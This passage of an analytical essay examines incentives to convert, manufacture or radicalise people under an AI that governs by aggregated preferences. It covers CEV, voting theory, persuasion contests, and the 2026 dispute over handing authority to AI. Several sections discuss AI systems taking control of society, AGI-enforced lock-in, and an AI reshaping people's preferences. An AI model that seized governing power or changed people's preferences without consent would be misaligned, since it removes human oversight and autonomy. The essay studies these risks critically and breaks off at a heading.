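# Incentives to change other people's preferences when an AI governs by those preferences

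## What it means for an AI to govern by people's preferences

Preference-responsive AI governance is an arrangement in which an AI chooses outcomes according to the preferences of the people it governs. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. An early question in that field was whose goals an AI should serve if it became powerful enough to run a society. Serving everyone's goals seems fair, but it means that anyone who changes what a person wants, such as a political party, a church or a parent, also gains a little influence over what the AI does.

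No AI governs a country, and the proposals for one leave large parts unspecified. Claims about how people would behave under one therefore rest on theory and on how people already compete to influence one another's opinions.

### Ruling AIs and AIs that take orders

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted powerful AIs by how much they act on their own. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists the main types: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of goals that may be very long-range. In that broad sense, even an AI with an ordinary office job would be a sovereign. The narrower sense that matters for government is an AI that acts on its own authority over a whole society, without waiting for instructions.

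An AI that takes orders has some advantages. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, describes an AI that receives orders of limited scope, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort. It can pause to ask its users what they meant, and its builders can limit its abilities to what the task needs. The drawback is that whoever gives the orders may be tempted to use it for their own benefit, and they have a new opportunity each time they use it. With a sovereign, people face that temptation mainly while they are building it, when they may not yet have any special power over everyone else.

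Bostrom remarks that the line between genies and sovereigns is a fine one. In an exchange beneath the Arbital entry, one participant imagines a genie that consults its human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have said. Such a genie mostly acts without orders, but its actions still depend on what its human has come to want, so the problem of influence is not limited to full sovereigns.

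Once an AI acts without orders, somebody has to decide what goals it should pursue, and its builders are best placed to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, thought they should decline, partly because choosing for everyone would be unfair and partly because they could choose badly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he wrote that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Builders who write down a short list of moral principles will also leave out most of what people care about, and if the AI is powerful enough, later generations may be unable to correct the omissions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle.

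Arbital also argues, on more political grounds, that groups with opposed values may find it easier to agree in advance on consulting everybody than on either side's program. Similarly, two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to settle the question by experiment. Under such an agreement, an animal-rights activist would not need to seize control of the AI to get animals protected.

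In Yudkowsky's version of the idea, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI acts on what humanity's idealized wishes would agree on, which may differ from what people want today. He conceded that the programmers would still choose the starting point, with a large effect on everyone else, and he called the essay obsolete in its own text, two days after first writing it. The general argument has lasted longer than the details, and it is a good argument against rule by the AI's builders. It is weaker as an argument that having the AI follow the public removes the temptation to seek its power, because a group that cannot take control of the AI can still try to gain that power by changing what the public wants.

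### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI company leaders began arguing openly about whether anyone should hand decisions to a superintelligent AI, meaning one that far exceeds human ability. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. She also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about areas where people might step back in favor of AI. In a February 2026 interview, he spoke of turning "life-critical" cases over to it. His 2024 essay came closer than anything else in the dispute to the idea of governing by people's preferences. It described a possible economy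 where AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, and said that judgment could derive from human values.

Rivals had been objecting for weeks, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Amodei answered Axios the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will and saying AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes handing government to AI but takes a more mixed view of automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).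 Anthropic pointed out that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story. On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

None of these executives publicly defended an AI ruler, but the question still matters. In a lecture that October, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry has largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. According to him, people share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he despises it. If he is right about the industry, an AI could gain governing power one delegated decision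 at a time, without anyone choosing whose preferences it follows.

### What a preference is

A person prefers one outcome to another if she would rather the first came about. Her preferences can concern anything from lunch to the constitution, and they depend on several things in her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines these into a single variable, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what an AI does. This is convenient for the paper's mathematics, but influence affects these components in different ways.

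One way to change what people ask for is to change their beliefs. Arbital gives the example of someone who asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. If he is told about the poison, he will no longer ask for the juice, though his deeper aims haven't changed. Anyone who steers people through their beliefs has to give them evidence or lies, and better information can undo the lies.

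Facts can't refute a taste, such as liking pineapple on pizza, but habit and exposure can change it. Tastes mostly concern the person's own life, so outsiders usually have little reason to change them, except perhaps to sell something or to reduce demand for something they want themselves.

A person's moral values can conflict with their tastes. Arbital mentions a vegetarian who would like pepperoni best but would not appreciate being served it. Argument, example and upbringing can all change values. Arbital also describes a man set on revenge against a rival family. A long talk about what revenge does to civilizations might dissuade him. Most people would call that talk a good influence, but it is still one person changing what another wants, and writing a rule that distinguishes it from indoctrination is harder than the example suggests.

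External preferences are preferences about how other people live or what they receive. They can overlap with the other categories, since a wish about one's neighbors can come from a false belief, a matter of taste or a moral conviction. Arbital gives the example of a woman who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes she acts out of goodness of heart. If she could see a printout of her own emotions, she would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear them. Someone looking for converts has the most to gain from spreading external preferences. Persuading others to share his favorite food does him no political good, but persuading them to share his view of how everyone should live gives that view more weight with the AI.

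### Turning many preferences into one decision

People disagree, so a ruling AI needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Three kinds of rule come up often.

Majority rule picks the option that more people prefer. With more than two options, one common version picks whichever would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. How strongly people feel has no effect. The essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a bloc of 51% that agrees about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer. An AI bound by majority rule would make the 49% suffer.

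A second approach is to maximize total satisfaction. The AI scores every outcome for each person, sums the scores and chooses the outcome with the highest total, so a few people who care intensely can outweigh many who barely care. The scores need a common scale, and a poor choice of scale can badly distort the result. The same essay describes one standard method under which a person who rates a single outcome at the maximum and everything else at the minimum would outvote billions.

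Under bargaining, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate a package. How much a delegate can get depends on what happens if the talks fail. In one version, the fallback is a lottery in which anyone might win the right to decide, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to small groups.

### Lying about preferences and changing them

A person can manipulate any of these rules in two ways. She can misreport what she herself wants, or she can convert others, which means actually changing what they want, by any method.

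Suppose 100 townspeople vote on a building, and the option with the most votes wins. Forty want a park, 35 a swimming pool and 25 a library, and the library's supporters would all take the pool over the park. If everyone votes honestly, the park wins. If the library's supporters pretend to want the pool most, the pool wins with 60 votes, so they get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Suppose instead that a keen swimmer persuades three of the park's supporters that a pool would be better. Everyone then votes honestly, and the pool wins with 38 votes to the park's 37 and the library's 25.

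The best-known result about strategic voting concerns only the first of these. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Under any such rule, either one person is a dictator, whose favorite among those options always wins, or somebody can sometimes do better by lying about their ranking.

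That is a problem for voting procedures, but it might matter less for a superintelligent ruler, which might not need to ask people what they want. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* assumes, for the sake of argument, a flawless method of finding out what each person wants. Under that assumption, misreporting preferences no longer works. Converting people to other preferences still works just as well, because their new preferences are real and the method would detect them.

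The theorem doesn't address conversion because it takes preferences as given. It compares what a voter gets by telling the truth with what she gets by lying, while holding everyone's preferences fixed. A rule can therefore be immune to lying and still reward conversion. A majority vote between two options falls outside the theorem, and nobody can gain by lying in it, because a false ballot only helps the option the voter likes less. Yet if the vote stands at 51 to 49, the losing side needs only two converts to win. Dictatorship is also immune to lying, but converting the dictator is enough to change the outcome.

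The conversion incentive is the gain a person or group can expect from converting others, minus the effort and money it takes to convert them. Its size depends heavily on the aggregation rule and on how opinion is already divided. Under majority rule, for example, converting two people would flip a 51 to 49 vote but wouldn't change the result of an 80 to 20 vote.

### The families of remedy

Most alignment methods make the same assumption as the theorem. Carroll and colleagues point out that these methods treat preferences as static, when in fact many are influenceable, which means that the very actions under evaluation can change them. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Which Alice should it obey? They compared eight possible answers to questions of this kind. Every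 one either tended to permit influence that people would not want or was so cautious that, in many settings, the AI's best course was to do nothing. Their subject was an AI's influence on the person it serves, so the result does not carry over automatically to people influencing one another. The puzzle about which version of a person has authority is the same, though, and their failure to find a clean answer is a reason to expect trouble from the remedies that writers have proposed for conversion:

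- A fixed-date rule counts only the preferences people held on a stated date, so later converts add nothing, at the risk of lock-in, a state in which present values govern the future and nobody can revise them.
- Idealization replaces people's actual preferences with those they would have under better conditions, such as fuller knowledge and longer reflection, in the hope that the effects of propaganda would wash out.
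- A test of origin discounts a preference because of how the person came to hold it, for instance through deception.
- Constrained change lets preferences keep moving, and limits how the AI may respond to the movement or what may cause it.
- A per-person share gives each individual a fixed portion of resources to use as he or she wishes, which leaves less for a majority to win.
- Restrictions on propaganda leave the aggregation rule alone and act on the people doing the persuading.

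## Why winning converts can win outcomes

Each of these remedies gives something up, so it matters whether the conversion incentive is strong enough to need one. The argument that it is starts from three premises:

1. What the AI does depends on what people prefer.
2. People can change one another's preferences, at some cost.
3. Some groups care a great deal about what everyone gets, and not only about their own lives.

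If all three hold, a group can sometimes do better by paying for converts than by living with the opinions it finds. Write S for the group's stake, which is how much its members would gain, by their own lights, if their policy won. Write ΔP for the amount by which a campaign would raise the chance of winning, and C for what the campaign costs. Converting people pays when

ΔP × S > C.

The first premise follows from the definition of preference-responsive AI governance, although several of the remedies try to weaken the link between preferences and outcomes. For the second, Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses an economic model of democracy to work out what a rational persuader would do. In the model, a ruling elite wants one of two policies and needs the support of half the public. Enacting the policy brings the elite a benefit H. Changing opinion is costly, and the cost rises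 at an increasing rate as the elite persuades more people, because a few people are easier to win over than a whole society.

When this elite has no future rounds to plan for, its best course is to do nothing if the public already agrees. If the public disagrees, the elite should move opinion exactly to the halfway mark if that costs less than H, and otherwise give up. This cost condition is the inequality above with success certain. The model has no ruling AI, but this step requires only that a majority can choose the policy, whoever carries it out. As persuasion gets cheaper, a campaign becomes worthwhile even when the elite starts with less public support.

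Opinion surveys support the third premise. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about dogmatic and violent movements, cites a 2023 poll in which around 20% of American adults agreed that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion over all areas of American society". It also cites an estimate, based on 2013 polling across 39 countries, that around 350 million Muslims favor the death penalty for leaving Islam.

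The essay includes an original survey about punishment. In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever, and gave matching answers to two other questions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%. These percentages deserve little weight because the analysis kept only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents, the online samples were unrepresentative, and people often answer far-fetched hypotheticals carelessly. But the premise requires only that some groups have strong wishes about how other people live, and most countries have several such groups.

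Wealth may make such wishes more important. The same essay suggests that selfish wants are satisfied sooner than moral ones, since most people would be happy with a galaxy or two to themselves, while someone who wants the whole universe to be righteous would always want more. If AI makes a society very rich, people could fight less over material goods and compete mainly over how everyone else should live.

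### An example with 1,000 people

A hypothetical society of 1,000 people must have one policy for everybody. 480 people want policy A and 520 want policy B. Each person values winning at 100 units, and converting one person takes 50 units of effort and money.

Under majority rule, B wins. If A's supporters convert 21 people, A wins by 501 to 499. The campaign costs 21 × 50 = 1,050 units, and the original 480 supporters gain 480 × 100 = 48,000.

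The gain is so much larger than the resources used that the campaign would still be worthwhile under far less favorable assumptions. It would be worthwhile if each convert took 2,000 units to win, or if the campaign had only a 3% chance of working, since 3% of 48,000 is 1,440. It would even be worthwhile if A's supporters hardly cared, because a stake of 3 units each also comes to 1,440. So the third premise is stronger than it has to be. A mild wish about other people's lives is enough to make the campaign worthwhile when opinion is nearly balanced and persuasion takes few resources.

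A lopsided society is safer. If only 300 people wanted A, they would need 201 converts. At 50 units per convert, they would spend 10,050 units to gain 30,000, which would still be worth it. But the amount per convert is unlikely to stay flat, because the easiest people to persuade come over first. The two-hundredth convert could take many times as many units as the first. The gain is also this large only because the winning side decides for everyone, which it would not do if each person had a fixed share of resources.

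The change leaves society worse off by the standards people started with. A produces 48,000 units of satisfaction, compared with the 52,000 B would have produced, and A's supporters spent another 1,050 to bring the change about. B's supporters have the same reason to campaign in response.

A's side could also add people instead of converting them. In the example, it would need 41 new supporters instead of 21 converts, because each convert also leaves the other side. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a short story on the forum LessWrong, a villain learns that an AI is about to act on the idealized wishes of humanity, with equal weight for everyone. He uploads his mind to a computer and makes a trillion copies, which leaves the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight.

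The story is far-fetched for people but less so for AIs. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that most new minds will probably be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen. If the ruling AI counts those preferences, creating supporters could be easier than persuading anyone.

### Making supporters more extreme

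Under a rule that adds up everyone's satisfaction, A's leaders can also win without converting anyone, by making A's supporters slightly more fervent. Before any campaign, B leads by 52,000 to 48,000. If each of A's 480 supporters comes to value winning at 109 units instead of 100, A's total rises to 480 × 109 = 52,320, and A wins.

| What A's side does | Majority rule | Summed satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
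| Nothing | B wins, 520 to 480 | B wins, 52,000 to 48,000 |
| Converts 21 people | A wins, 501 to 499 | A wins, 50,100 to 49,900 |
| Raises its own stake from 100 to 109 | B wins, 520 to 480 | A wins, 52,320 to 52,000 |
| Adds 41 new supporters | A wins, 521 to 520 | A wins, 52,100 to 52,000 |

Stirring up supporters would take less effort than converting opponents if it took less than about 2 units per supporter. That seems plausible, since the leaders' audience would already agree with them. The leaders could also win by turning just 40 of their 480 supporters into zealots who value winning at 201 units each, or by making B's supporters care slightly less, with a stake of 92 units each.

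An obvious fix is to rescale people's scores so that everyone's best outcome gets the same score, and so does everyone's worst. With only two options, this turns the rule back into majority rule. With many options, the result depends on how the AI rescales the scores.

One method rescales each person's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* explains why this method lets a single-minded person outvote billions. An ordinary person finds many possible futures close to ideal and many close to terrible. Bob, the essay's single-minded man, likes exactly one, so nearly all of his scores are identical and have almost no variance. Rescaling them enormously magnifies his preference for that one future. In the essay, Bob is a rare kind of mind who happens to exist, but under such a rule a movement would have good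 reason to produce people like him.

Bargaining with a lottery as the fallback has a nastier version of the same problem, because the delegates have to consider what each person would do if they won. In the essay's example, Bill believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The worse the harm he wants, the more the other delegates will concede to prevent it. If the AI can tell real preferences from pretended ones, Bill can't bluff, so a leader who wanted this advantage for his followers would have to make them really hate outsiders.

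Movements sometimes drift toward extremes without any such reward. The fanaticism essay describes "purity spirals", in which members compete to prove their commitment through harsher and harsher measures, as in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Technology could make the results harder to undo. Forethought imagines political extremists who make their loyalty to the party irrevocable by editing their own minds, partly to show others how deep it goes. How common this would be is unclear, but an aggregation rule that gave such people extra weight would encourage it.

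### What a narrow majority can do to everyone else

In the 1,000-person example, the losers only miss out on a policy they wanted, but losing can be much worse. If a united 51% would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, any rule that always picks the head-to-head winner (a Condorcet rule) has to give the majority what it wants.

Letting the AI choose among lotteries doesn't protect the 49%, because the majority will prefer the lottery that yields its favorite outcome with certainty. Designers also can't solve the problem by adopting the bargaining approach and removing the lottery that made Bill so powerful. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* points out that any united majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

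Real majorities are coalitions whose members disagree on many questions, and a member who may be in the minority next time has some reason to protect minorities now. The case is therefore a poor forecast of how real majorities would behave, but it is still a fair test of the rule, because nothing in the rule itself prevents the worst result.

People who aren't zealots can also have an incentive to convert others. Suppose that in a society of 1,000, a bloc of 510 is about to have the AI hurt the other 490, who would each lose 10,000 units. Converting eleven members of the bloc would give the 490 a majority. It would be rational for the 490 to give up as much as 4.9 million units in total to win those converts, and most people would think them right to try.

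### What an AI ruler adds to elections

Democracies already reward persuasion. Parties spend heavily on swing voters, and a 51 to 49 vote is counted the same way whether a parliament or an AI carries out the result. Yet narrow majorities don't usually destroy the people they outvote. It is reasonable to ask why an AI that follows people's preferences would make persuasion intolerable when elections haven't.

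One difference is enforcement. As *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* observes, nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without loss or risk. A majority that barely cares about the persecution won't vote for it if the likely result is civil war. In the example, if each of A's supporters would lose 100 units because of resistance from B's supporters, they would gain nothing by winning.

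An AI ruler could remove that deterrent. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that an AGI-based institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could build loyal AIs that far outnumber everyone else. It could then easily watch the population closely enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle uninhabited parts of space. Revolt, secession and emigration give a minority much of its bargaining power today, so a majority that no longer had to fear them could be much less considerate.

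Winning is also worth more when the result lasts. The loser of an election can try again in a few years, which limits the value of any one victory. If having policy A for a four-year term is worth 100 units to each supporter, having it for forty years could be worth 1,000, which could justify spending ten times as much on a campaign. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI-based institution could pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

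Forethought describes how a dominant power might do this with a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the text, give it control over the police and military, and keep copies of it in several places. It would periodically reload the original copy to check that the working versions had not drifted. The argument is that this would be feasible with advanced enough AI. It is much less clear whether anyone would choose to do it.

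An AI that keeps following people's current preferences wouldn't make a victory permanent. If A won by 501 to 499 and two converts switched back to B, B would win. A victory can become permanent if the winners use it to prevent a reversal, or if the AI consults people's preferences only once. Even a temporary first win carries this danger, because short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones. MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*.

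The last difference is that a constitution keeps some questions from being decided by vote, while an AI that does what the group wants has no such limits, and what the group wants may include changing people. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the deliberately trivial example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would like him to be different, and nobody involved cares about autonomy as such, so an AI that does what this group wants will change him.

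This could greatly reduce the work of winning converts. A's supporters would have to win over 21 people themselves, and could then have the AI convert the other 499. Forethought makes a similar point about dictators, who would have little need for surveillance or terror if they could design a population to endorse them.

Enforcement, permanence and scope all raise the stake S, but listening to people's preferences doesn't require any of the three. The danger grows with the amount of power that a narrow win delivers. An AI that set bus timetables by majority vote, under a constitution that people could amend, would give people little more reason to seek converts than a city council does.

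### Who would pay for the campaign

The 480 supporters of A gain 48,000 units in total, but each gains only 100, so no purely selfish supporter would pay 1,050 units for the whole campaign. Paying for one convert rarely makes sense either. It costs 50 units and changes the result only if exactly 20 other people also convert, so a supporter would have to think the chance of that was better than even. She would do better to let others pay and enjoy policy A if they succeed, but if every supporter reasons this way, nobody converts anyone.

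This free-rider problem is a serious objection to the argument as stated. Kunievsky avoids it by modeling a single elite that does all the persuading and receives all the benefits, but members of a scattered public can benefit from persuasion done by others.

Some organized groups have already more or less solved the problem of who pays for persuasion. Spread over 480 people, the campaign costs about 2.2 units each, which a church could collect in donations, a union in dues or a government in taxes. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay, gives a rough guess that the world spends tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda, but says no reliable figures exist. It also cites estimates that party workers write about one in every 200 posts on Chinese social media.

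Moral conviction can also solve this problem. Suppose a supporter believes that policy A would do everyone in the society 100 units of good, whether they want it or not. If she cares about each of the other 999 people just 2% as much as about herself, a win is worth about 2,100 units to her. She would therefore recruit all 21 converts herself. External preferences like hers can make one person's stake nearly as large as a whole group's.

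*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that ideologies compete, and that those whose followers recruit others and impose their beliefs tend to grow. A missionary may knock on doors because his faith requires it, without considering whether his next convert will be decisive. Groups like his would keep gaining influence over a preference-following AI even if none of their members had thought about it.

Fanatical movements also have advantages in organizing. Their members are unusually loyal and willing to sacrifice, sometimes even their lives. But the fanaticism essay also lists handicaps. Such movements have trouble building broad coalitions because they regard moderates as weak or corrupt, and societies that offer prosperity and freedom tend to attract more people than those that demand endless sacrifice. Fanaticism might therefore help A's leaders hold their 480 supporters together but make it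 harder to win the 21 more they need from among the people they despise.

So the incentive to win converts is real, but it is stronger for some groups than others. Large, loosely organized groups with modest interests, such as commuters or tenants, would mostly fail to campaign. States, churches, parties and determined believers would be much more likely to campaign, and their wishes would gain influence largely regardless of how many people shared them at the start.

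### When persuasion spreads the truth

Much persuasion is good for people. Kunievsky's elite can be benevolent. It may recognize the better policy before the public does and campaign only so that public opinion catches up. Classical liberalism began with a handful of Enlightenment philosophers, and within about 250 years it became an ideal that most governments at least claim to share. If the 520 supporters of B simply have their facts wrong, persuading 21 of them to support A is an improvement, and a rule that made conversion pointless would preserve the mistake.

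The gain from winning is the same whether the campaign is honest or not. Honesty mainly affects the cost. Suppose people check some of what they hear, so that a true case costs 25 units per convert and a false one costs 50. An honest campaign for A would then cost 525 units and a dishonest one 1,050. Both sums are tiny next to the gain of 48,000, so dishonest campaigners would go ahead too. Cost alone would deter them only if a false case cost more than about 2,285 units per convert.

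Better persuasion technology could shrink even the discount. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that an idea's success currently depends partly on whether it is true and partly on chance, and that followers pass ideas on imperfectly. Highly effective persuasion would make truth matter less and help followers pass ideas on more accurately, which would favor ideologies whose followers spread them aggressively. The essay's near-term forecasts of AI capabilities are out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on when those capabilities arrive.

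Many of the disputes that matter most here also aren't about facts. If A would close every shop on the Sabbath and B would leave them open, people can check what each policy would do to trade and leisure, but not whether a whole society ought to keep the Sabbath. On that question, the truth may not make it easier for either side to win converts.

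## How rival groups would shape opinion over time

So far, A has campaigned only once, and without opposition. Real opponents would campaign too, and each side would know that public opinion after one round was the starting point for the next. This affects how much the groups would spend and whether they would want a divided or united public.

### Following voters and shaping them

In the standard economic theory of elections, which Anthony Downs set out in 1957, voters' preferences are given and parties win by moving toward them. Dunleavy and Ward (1981), in *Exogenous Voter Preferences and Parties with State Power*, argued that parties can also bring voters' preferences into line with their own position. In a later chapter, Ward points out that Downs himself wrote that parties "will also attempt to move voters towards their own location". Theorists who built formal models mostly neglected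 this point.

It is less clear that parties can change people's preferences. From 1979 to 1992, Britain's Conservative governments sold council houses (publicly owned rental homes) and shares in privatized companies. Stubager (2003), in *Preference-shaping*, tested whether owning these assets moved the buyers toward Conservative views on the economy and found little evidence that it did. His study covers one country and one indirect method, so it is only weak evidence about direct persuasion.

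Under a preference-following AI, rival groups would have more reason to shape public opinion than to follow it. A party that mainly wants office can drop an unpopular policy and still win. But if an AI governs, there may be no office to win, and a church that wants every shop closed on the Sabbath gains nothing by dropping that demand. If the public disagrees, the church has to change people's minds to get the shops closed.

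### One elite that is unsure what it will want

In the full version of Kunievsky's model, society chooses between policies 0 and 1 in every period. A share p of the public supports policy 1. The majority gets its policy, and if p is exactly one half, the ruling elite chooses. As before, the elite gains H whenever its preferred policy is in place, and moving opinion by x has a convex cost c(x), which rises at an increasing rate.

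The elite's reach, Δ, is the furthest it would move opinion to win a single period's policy. It is the distance at which the cost equals the benefit:

c(Δ) = H.

If c(x) = kx² and H = 1, then Δ = √(1/k). With k = 100, the reach is 0.1, so the elite would campaign for a policy that already had a little over 40% support, but not for a less popular one. Cutting k to 25 doubles the reach to 0.2, and the elite would campaign for a policy with just over 30% support. At k = 4, the reach is 0.5, so even a policy that the whole public opposes is within reach.

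Higher stakes extend the reach of persuasion, just as easier persuasion does. In general the reach is Δ = √(H/k), so making victory four times as valuable doubles it. An AI ruler that made victories last longer could therefore expose much larger majorities to attack, even if persuasion got no easier.

The elite also has to plan ahead, because it knows which policy it wants today but not which it will want next period. Suppose k = 25 and 40% of the public supports policy 1. The elite wants policy 0 today, which it already has, and is equally likely to want either policy next period. If it waits and then wants policy 1, it will have to move opinion by ten points at a cost of 25 × 0.1² = 0.25. The expected cost of waiting is half of that, 0.125. Two small moves cost less than one big one, so the elite does better by persuading some people today to support policy 1, even though it currently wants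 policy 0. Raising support for policy 1 to 43.3% costs about 0.028 now and an expected 0.056 later, a third less in total than waiting.

The elite would never gain by moving opinion away from an even split. A majority of 51% secures the policy as surely as one of 90%, so enlarging it costs money, gains nothing and makes a later reversal more expensive. Kunievsky proves this both for two periods and for an endless series of them. The elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward an even split, and if opinion reaches an even split, the elite keeps it there. The paper calls this the "polarization pull", where polarization means only that the public is evenly divided, not that the two halves dislike each other.

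Kunievsky also proves that when persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite's next move toward the middle is at least as large as before. But the proof holds the value of future periods fixed, so it covers only a temporary fall in cost. If k fell permanently in the example above, the elite would still stop at 43.3%, because the costs of moving now and moving later would fall in proportion. The evidence on the effects of a permanent fall comes from Kunievsky's numerical solutions, in which the elite intervenes from a wider range of starting points and reaches an even split sooner.

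Nearly balanced opinion is bad for a preference-following AI under majority rule, because that is when the incentive to convert people is strongest. A single dominant persuader whose aims could change would have a reason to keep opinion balanced.

### Two elites that take turns

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite of the first. They alternate in power, and only the one in power can shift opinion. In the simplest version, elite A moves first, elite B moves second, and then the game ends.

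If A leaves opinion close enough to one half for B to shift the majority, B will get whatever it wants in the second period. So A's options worth considering are to leave opinion alone, move it to one half, or move it to either edge of B's reach, at ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. At the edges, B would have to spend as much as the policy is worth to it to overturn the majority, so it leaves opinion alone. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". They protect A only if A still wants the policy the majority favors.

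Suppose 55% of the public supports policy 1, A wants that policy today, and there is an 80% chance that A will still want it next period. Again H = 1, and both periods count equally. If A does nothing, it gets 1 today and nothing next period. If A builds a majority that is too costly for B to overturn, it gains an expected 0.8 next period, minus the cost of building that majority.

| Cost of persuasion, k | B's reach | Support needed to deter B | Cost to A, starting from 55% |
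|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 70% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.81 |

In the first two rows, A builds the larger majority. In the last row, only unanimity would be safe, but it would cost slightly more than it was worth, so A leaves opinion at 55% and B overturns the policy. Below k = 4, no majority is safe. So as persuasion gets cheaper, A at first needs an increasingly large majority, and eventually has no reason to build one.

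Kunievsky proves the two-period result, including that A's best move is always one of the four. For longer rivalries, the paper assumes a quadratic cost and computes numerically how two forward-looking elites would play over 600 periods. When persuasion is expensive, opinion can settle at a lopsided split that neither side tries to change. When it is cheap, neither side can deter the other, and opinion converges on an even split. These patterns hold at the values Kunievsky tried, and other values or cost functions might give different ones.

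The long-run calculations also have each elite respond only to current opinion and its own current aims, not to its rival's past behavior. This rules out a truce in which each side holds back as long as the other does, though groups that expected to face each other for decades would have good reason to try one.

### How much rivals spend

Kunievsky's elites take turns, but most rivals campaign at the same time. Economists often model such rivalries as a Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock. Two groups compete for a prize worth V to each. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain is

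V × x/(x + y) − x.

One more unit of spending raises the first group's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². The group should keep spending until that increase is worth exactly one unit, when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so x = y and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, which means each spends V/4.

Together, the two groups spend half of what each has at stake. Each still wins half the time, as it would if neither campaigned. But neither can safely stop, because a group that spends nothing against an active rival is certain to lose. In the 1,000-person society, where each side's stake was about 50,000 units, each would spend roughly 12,500, compared with 1,050 for an unopposed campaign.

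The fraction of the prize's value that rival groups spend depends on how many groups compete and how much a small lead in spending improves the chance of winning. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a general formula with a parameter τ, which is higher when a small lead matters more. Two equal rivals each spend τV/4, where V is the value of the prize, so at τ = 2 their combined spending equals the prize's full value. At τ = 1, ten equal rivals would together spend 90% of that value.

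Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, explain why persuasion might follow a formula like Tullock's. They model the audience as something like a court that hears evidence from both sides and updates its beliefs. If the campaigners are unsure which way the audience leans initially, such a formula can result. If they know exactly, whoever spends more is certain to win, and two equal rivals will together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. An AI ruler that published very accurate readings of public opinion might therefore make campaigns more wasteful.

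Tullock's formula makes success depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, but other formulas are also plausible. The economist Hirshleifer noted that results change significantly if success depends on the difference between their efforts instead. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016) studied persuasion contests of this second type. In one version, a group's best level of spending doesn't depend on what its rival spends, so there is no arms race, and both sides spend little if the audience is hard to move. Half the prize is therefore a useful benchmark but shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

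Rival groups wouldn't necessarily ruin themselves by competing over several rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total spending stays below the value of the prize in any contest that can end after a finite number of rounds. The upper limit on spending approaches the prize's full value as the minimum number of rounds increases. But if the winner could lock in its values, the prize would be control of the distant future, and even a small fraction of that could justify spending most of what a group had.

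### When rival campaigns cancel out

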